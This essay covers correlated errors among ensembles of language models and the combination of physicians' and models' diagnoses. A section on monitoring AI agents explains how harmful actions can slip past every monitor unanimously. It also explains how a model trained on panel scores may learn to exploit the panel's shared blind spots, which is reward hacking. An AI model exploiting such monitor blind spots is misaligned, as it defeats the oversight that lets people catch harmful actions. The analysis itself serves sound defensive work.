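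Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model, but none of 4,928 mixtures beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

Choosing panel members by how they write may also help. Tieman and Markou selected panels of five models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. Under majority vote, these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels, and slightly more right ones. The method needs no labelled questions from the task itself, so it is practical for new applications.

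The largest gain comes from a study of legal questions, *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026). A vote of nine experts from several model families reached 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for the best single model used without examples. The best vote among three prompts to a single model reached 87.2%. Having nine votes instead of three may explain some of the difference, but models from different families also disagreed more often than models from the same family (on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4%).

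Elsewhere the gains were small. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), the best five-model panel answered 92.5% of bioengineering questions correctly, against 90.0% for the best single model. One of the five models had only 0.8 billion parameters, which suggests that even a weak model can add useful votes. But the researchers picked that panel from all possible combinations using the same 359 questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

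Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of the strongest members, whose votes were largely redundant, with models ranked fifteenth or lower. In all eight tests, at least one such replacement made the majority vote more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and increased the diversity of the panel's errors by at least a quarter. They also selected panels on the same items used for scoring, so gains this small may partly reflect that selection.

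Using different companies' models is a reasonable starting point. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which used panels to judge the behaviour of AI agents, the two most accurate three-judge panels each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But in Kohli's study, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

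### What this means for monitoring

Suppose a company uses five models to look for harmful actions by an AI agent, and each model misses 10% of them. If the misses were independent, all five would miss one harmful action in 100,000. But if 3% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the models recognizes, at least 30 in every 1,000 will get past all five, even though each model still misses 10% overall. The models would approve these actions unanimously, so no disagreement would alert anyone, as when two checkers accept the same false claim.

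A unanimous label is still more likely to be right than a disputed one. In the main test of the nine judges, unanimous labels were wrong 9.1% of the time, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items on which the judges disagreed. A person who reviewed only the disputed items would have seen about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have had to read 68% of the items. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous labels would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so anyone who treated unanimity as near-certainty would have underestimated the risk of error several hundredfold.

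A company can estimate how far to trust a unanimous verdict by running its panel on cases with known answers. The most useful results are how often unanimous verdicts are wrong and how often every monitor misses the same violation. Each monitor's accuracy and the average correlation between pairs can't replace these two rates, as the red and blue panels show. The known answers have to come from outside the panel, because a mistake that all the models share would otherwise be counted as correct.

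Showing that fewer than 1% of violations escape every monitor takes about 300 known violations, each caught by at least one monitor. Harmless cases don't count towards that number. The test should also resemble actual use. Monitors that write free-text assessments may fail together more often than a multiple-choice test suggests, and monitors that can read each other's verdicts need to be tested with that access.

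The rule for combining a panel's votes also affects which violations it misses. If a single flag raises an alarm, the panel misses only the violations that every monitor misses. Under a majority rule, it also misses those that most monitors miss. The single-flag rule causes more false alarms, however. If each of five monitors flags 2% of harmless actions, the panel will flag between 2% and 10% of them, depending on how much those mistakes overlap. This may be acceptable when people can review the alarms quickly.

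Under a majority rule, an extra model can change the result only where the existing votes are nearly tied, so its accuracy on those cases matters more than its overall accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the nine judges raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while removing Llama 4 Scout, which was slightly less accurate by itself, lowered it by 0.1. These differences are small and could partly be chance, but they illustrate why a stronger model isn't always the better addition. If a panel of monitors raises an alarm whenever any one of them objects, a new monitor helps only by catching violations that all the others miss. It could be a person or a conventional program that checks one specific rule, instead of a language model.

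A panel's job is harder when developers also use its scores to train the model it monitors. Training rewards whatever the panel rates highly, including behaviour that all its members wrongly approve of. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that such an error shifts the panel's average score without creating any disagreement. The model may then learn to exploit the mistakes that the panel can't detect, in which case a joint-miss rate measured before training would be too low. Developers would have to measure the rate again on the trained model's behaviour, using verdicts from someone outside the panel.

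## Doctors and language models diagnosing together

A large panel of language models may be worth only about two independent votes, because its members share so many mistakes. A person who makes different mistakes can add more than another model would, even if the person is less accurate, so alien errors are an advantage when people and models work together. People are poor at predicting which questions a model will get wrong, but they don't have to predict this if each answers separately and a program combines the answers.

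### The most a combination can gain

Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly. The table shows three ways their mistakes could overlap.

| | Same errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the doctor right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Neither right | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Most that combining them could achieve | 80 | 96 | 100 |

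The pair would reach the figures in the last row only if someone always knew whom to believe when the doctor and the model disagreed. Someone who tossed a coin would get 80 right in all three cases, no better than the doctor or the model alone. So a doctor and a model that make different errors can improve on either alone only if they have a good way to settle disagreements, such as asking a third diagnostician and following the majority.

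### Combining ranked lists

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit cases for others to diagnose. One case describes a 40-year-old woman whose chest pain has been getting worse for two weeks. She has a cough, a fever, shortness of breath and wheezing, and her X-ray is normal. Medical editors had checked the official diagnosis for each case before anyone tried to solve it.

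The researchers collected 40,762 answers to 2,133 cases from about 3,700 physicians, more than half of them still in training. Each answer was a single diagnosis or a list ranked from most to least likely. Five models each listed their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases. The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all now several generations old.

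A program first matched the answers to a standard catalogue of medical terms, so that different names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis. It then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = sum, over everyone who listed it, of (that member's weight / the rank they gave it)

Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weights. One physician ranks pneumonia first, the other asthma, and the model bronchitis, but all three rank histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection, second. Histoplasmosis scores 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the other diagnoses score 1 each, so the group's first choice is a diagnosis that no member ranked first.

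The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest. A correct diagnosis raised a member's weight, and raised it more when the others in the group were wrong. All physicians shared one weight, because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Even when every member counted equally, mixed groups generally still did better than single physicians or models.

### Accuracy of physicians, models and mixed groups

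The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among the first five. The figures for models come from an earlier version of the study, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024), and may differ slightly from the final ones.

| | Correct diagnosis in the first five |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 44.8% |
| One physician (average) | about 51% |
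| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 62.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.0% |
| All five models | 71.8% |
| Five physicians | about 78% |

Adding a model improved physicians' accuracy at every group size, and even Llama 2 usually helped a little. Five physicians alone were 78% accurate, and they did better with a model. Each model also did better when paired with one physician, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models helped a group of physicians more than adding another physician did.

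Counting the first five diagnoses favours the models somewhat, because they had to list five and a physician could stop at one. Groups of physicians may also do well partly because their combined lists are longer. But adding a model also helped when only the first diagnosis counted, so longer lists can't explain the whole gain. Combining the five models with each other didn't improve the first diagnosis (48.2%, compared with 48.7% for Claude 3 Opus alone).

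### When one side missed the diagnosis

Mixed groups did better because physicians and models often listed diagnoses that the other had missed. The table compares a single physician with the strongest and the weakest model. Readers can calculate the shares of all cases from Zöller and colleagues' other figures.

| | Strongest model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Model missed the diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
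| Physician listed it in those cases | 30% | 38% |
| Only the physician listed it (share of all cases) | 10% | 21% |
| Physician missed the diagnosis | 49% | 49% |
| Model listed it in those cases | 51% | 31% |
| Only the model listed it (share of all cases) | 25% | 15% |
| Neither listed it (share of all cases) | 24% | 34% |

A physician and the strongest model together could therefore have found at most 76% of the diagnoses, ten percentage points more than the model alone. The actual pair did better than the model, so its accuracy was between 66% and 76%.

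Many cases were hard for both physicians and the strongest model. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30% of those the model missed. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 17% of the diagnoses, not 24%. The Max Planck Society's press release *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* therefore overstates the difference when it attributes the gain from combining physicians and models to systematically different errors that cancel each other out.

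When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did. This matters because the catalogue contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses can spread across many disorders while correct ones match. Wrong answers have much less room to spread on a multiple-choice test with four options.

Larger groups of physicians had less to gain from a model. Groups of five physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. The models did so in only 17% to 32% of the cases that the groups missed.

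Zöller and colleagues think the gains would probably be smaller in real clinics, because the platform chooses its cases partly for their educational value and may leave out many simple ones. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the Human Diagnosis Project.

### When a person decides whether to take advice

The physicians in this study never saw the models' answers. In practice, a doctor usually reads a model's suggestion and decides what to do with it, which requires judging whether the model is right about this patient. No one has to make that judgment when a group's separate answers are combined.

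*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the main results in standard deviations. Combinations did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. They did 0.46 better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

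This pattern probably arises because the person usually makes the final decision. Someone more accurate than the AI needs to accept only a few good suggestions to do better than either would alone, while someone less accurate has to accept most of the AI's answers just to match it. But the experiments varied widely, and most tested simpler systems than current language models. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, also reports that combinations of people and AI did better on tasks that involve creating something, which diagnosis does not.

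Trials with language models show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. Blinded experts scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

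Physicians did benefit from GPT-4 in a trial that tested their decisions about how to manage patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

How doctors and models exchange opinions may also matter. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians and a GPT system made separate diagnoses, and the system then summarized where it and each clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the system's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The system alone scored 90%. The gap between the system and the clinicians who used it wasn't statistically significant, but the trial gives no sign that the pair did better than the system alone.

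### Why people waste good advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares giving people an AI's advice with a method that keeps human and AI judgements separate. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer images, colonoscopies, fake videos and predictions of rearrest.

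On all ten sets, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person in the method sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the method gained more from accepting correct answers than it lost from accepting wrong ones.

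Some of the gain may come just from adding a second person. The method needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data, while advice always needed only one person. The method also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews. People could hardly tell these reviews from real ones, and a tiebreaker who is only guessing doesn't help.

### Whether the gain survives stronger models

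*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows mathematically that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone only if they correct each other's mistakes. If the pair always keeps an answer they agree on, it does better than the AI alone when the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. This becomes difficult as the AI improves. If a model is right on 95 of 100 cases, a doctor who corrects all five mistakes but wrongly overrules it six times still makes the result worse. In seven clinical studies, Campagner and colleagues found a pattern they call a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can make people less likely to correct it.

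Berger and colleagues' method has a similar limit, because it overrules the AI only when two people both disagree with it. Suppose each doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. The doctors correct the AI on 9.8% of cases (0.20 × 0.70²) and wrongly overrule it on 7.2% (0.80 × 0.30²), a net gain of 2.6 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they correct it on 4.9% and wrongly overrule it on 8.1%, a net loss of 3.2 points. In this example, the method stops helping when the AI is right about 84% of the time.

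The five models in the diagnosis study already show part of this decline. Cases in which only the physician had the correct diagnosis were about half as common with the strongest model as with the weakest. Most of the drop occurred because the stronger model missed fewer cases, but physicians also found a smaller share of the diagnoses it missed. Strong models' errors may be becoming more humanlike, or the remaining cases may be harder for everyone, as with the exam questions that strong models still miss. Five models from five companies are too few to establish a trend.

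Newer systems are further ahead of doctors. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the Doctorina system put the correct diagnosis first more often than each of eight primary care physicians, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each comparison used about 30 cases, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

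Doctors could still help a system that is more accurate than they are, because they could be right about some of the cases it misses. The system's greater accuracy also doesn't show how much it would help them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a model can become more accurate on its own by getting better at what an expert already knows, which adds little to the expert's judgement.

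Few researchers have measured this overlap directly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most work compares the accuracy of people and language models and pays less attention to how their errors are distributed. The best recent figures come from outside medicine. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which tested judgements about AI safety, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a model was right 65.3% of the time. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always knew which judgement to trust would have scored 78% to 79% by choosing between the people and one model, but 75% by choosing between the two models.

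People who are about as accurate as a model can therefore still add more to it than a second model would. How much they added also depended on the subject. People corrected the model relatively often on questions about deceptive AI, while on questions about bias and fairness the model was more often right where people were wrong.

When the best model is clearly ahead, combining its predictions with a person's can add nothing. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), experts and models predicted how well new ventures would do. Averaging the best expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no better than using Gemini alone, and no other pairing of a person with a model beat Gemini. The only pair that did slightly better was Gemini and GPT-5 Mini.

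Consulting models could also make people's errors more like the models' errors. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians working alone differed widely in how accurately they diagnosed extremely rare diseases, but with the AI's help their accuracies were all between 46.7% and 50.0%. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that they made the same mistakes, but physicians who rely on the same suggestions are likely to share more of them. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the doctor the model's.
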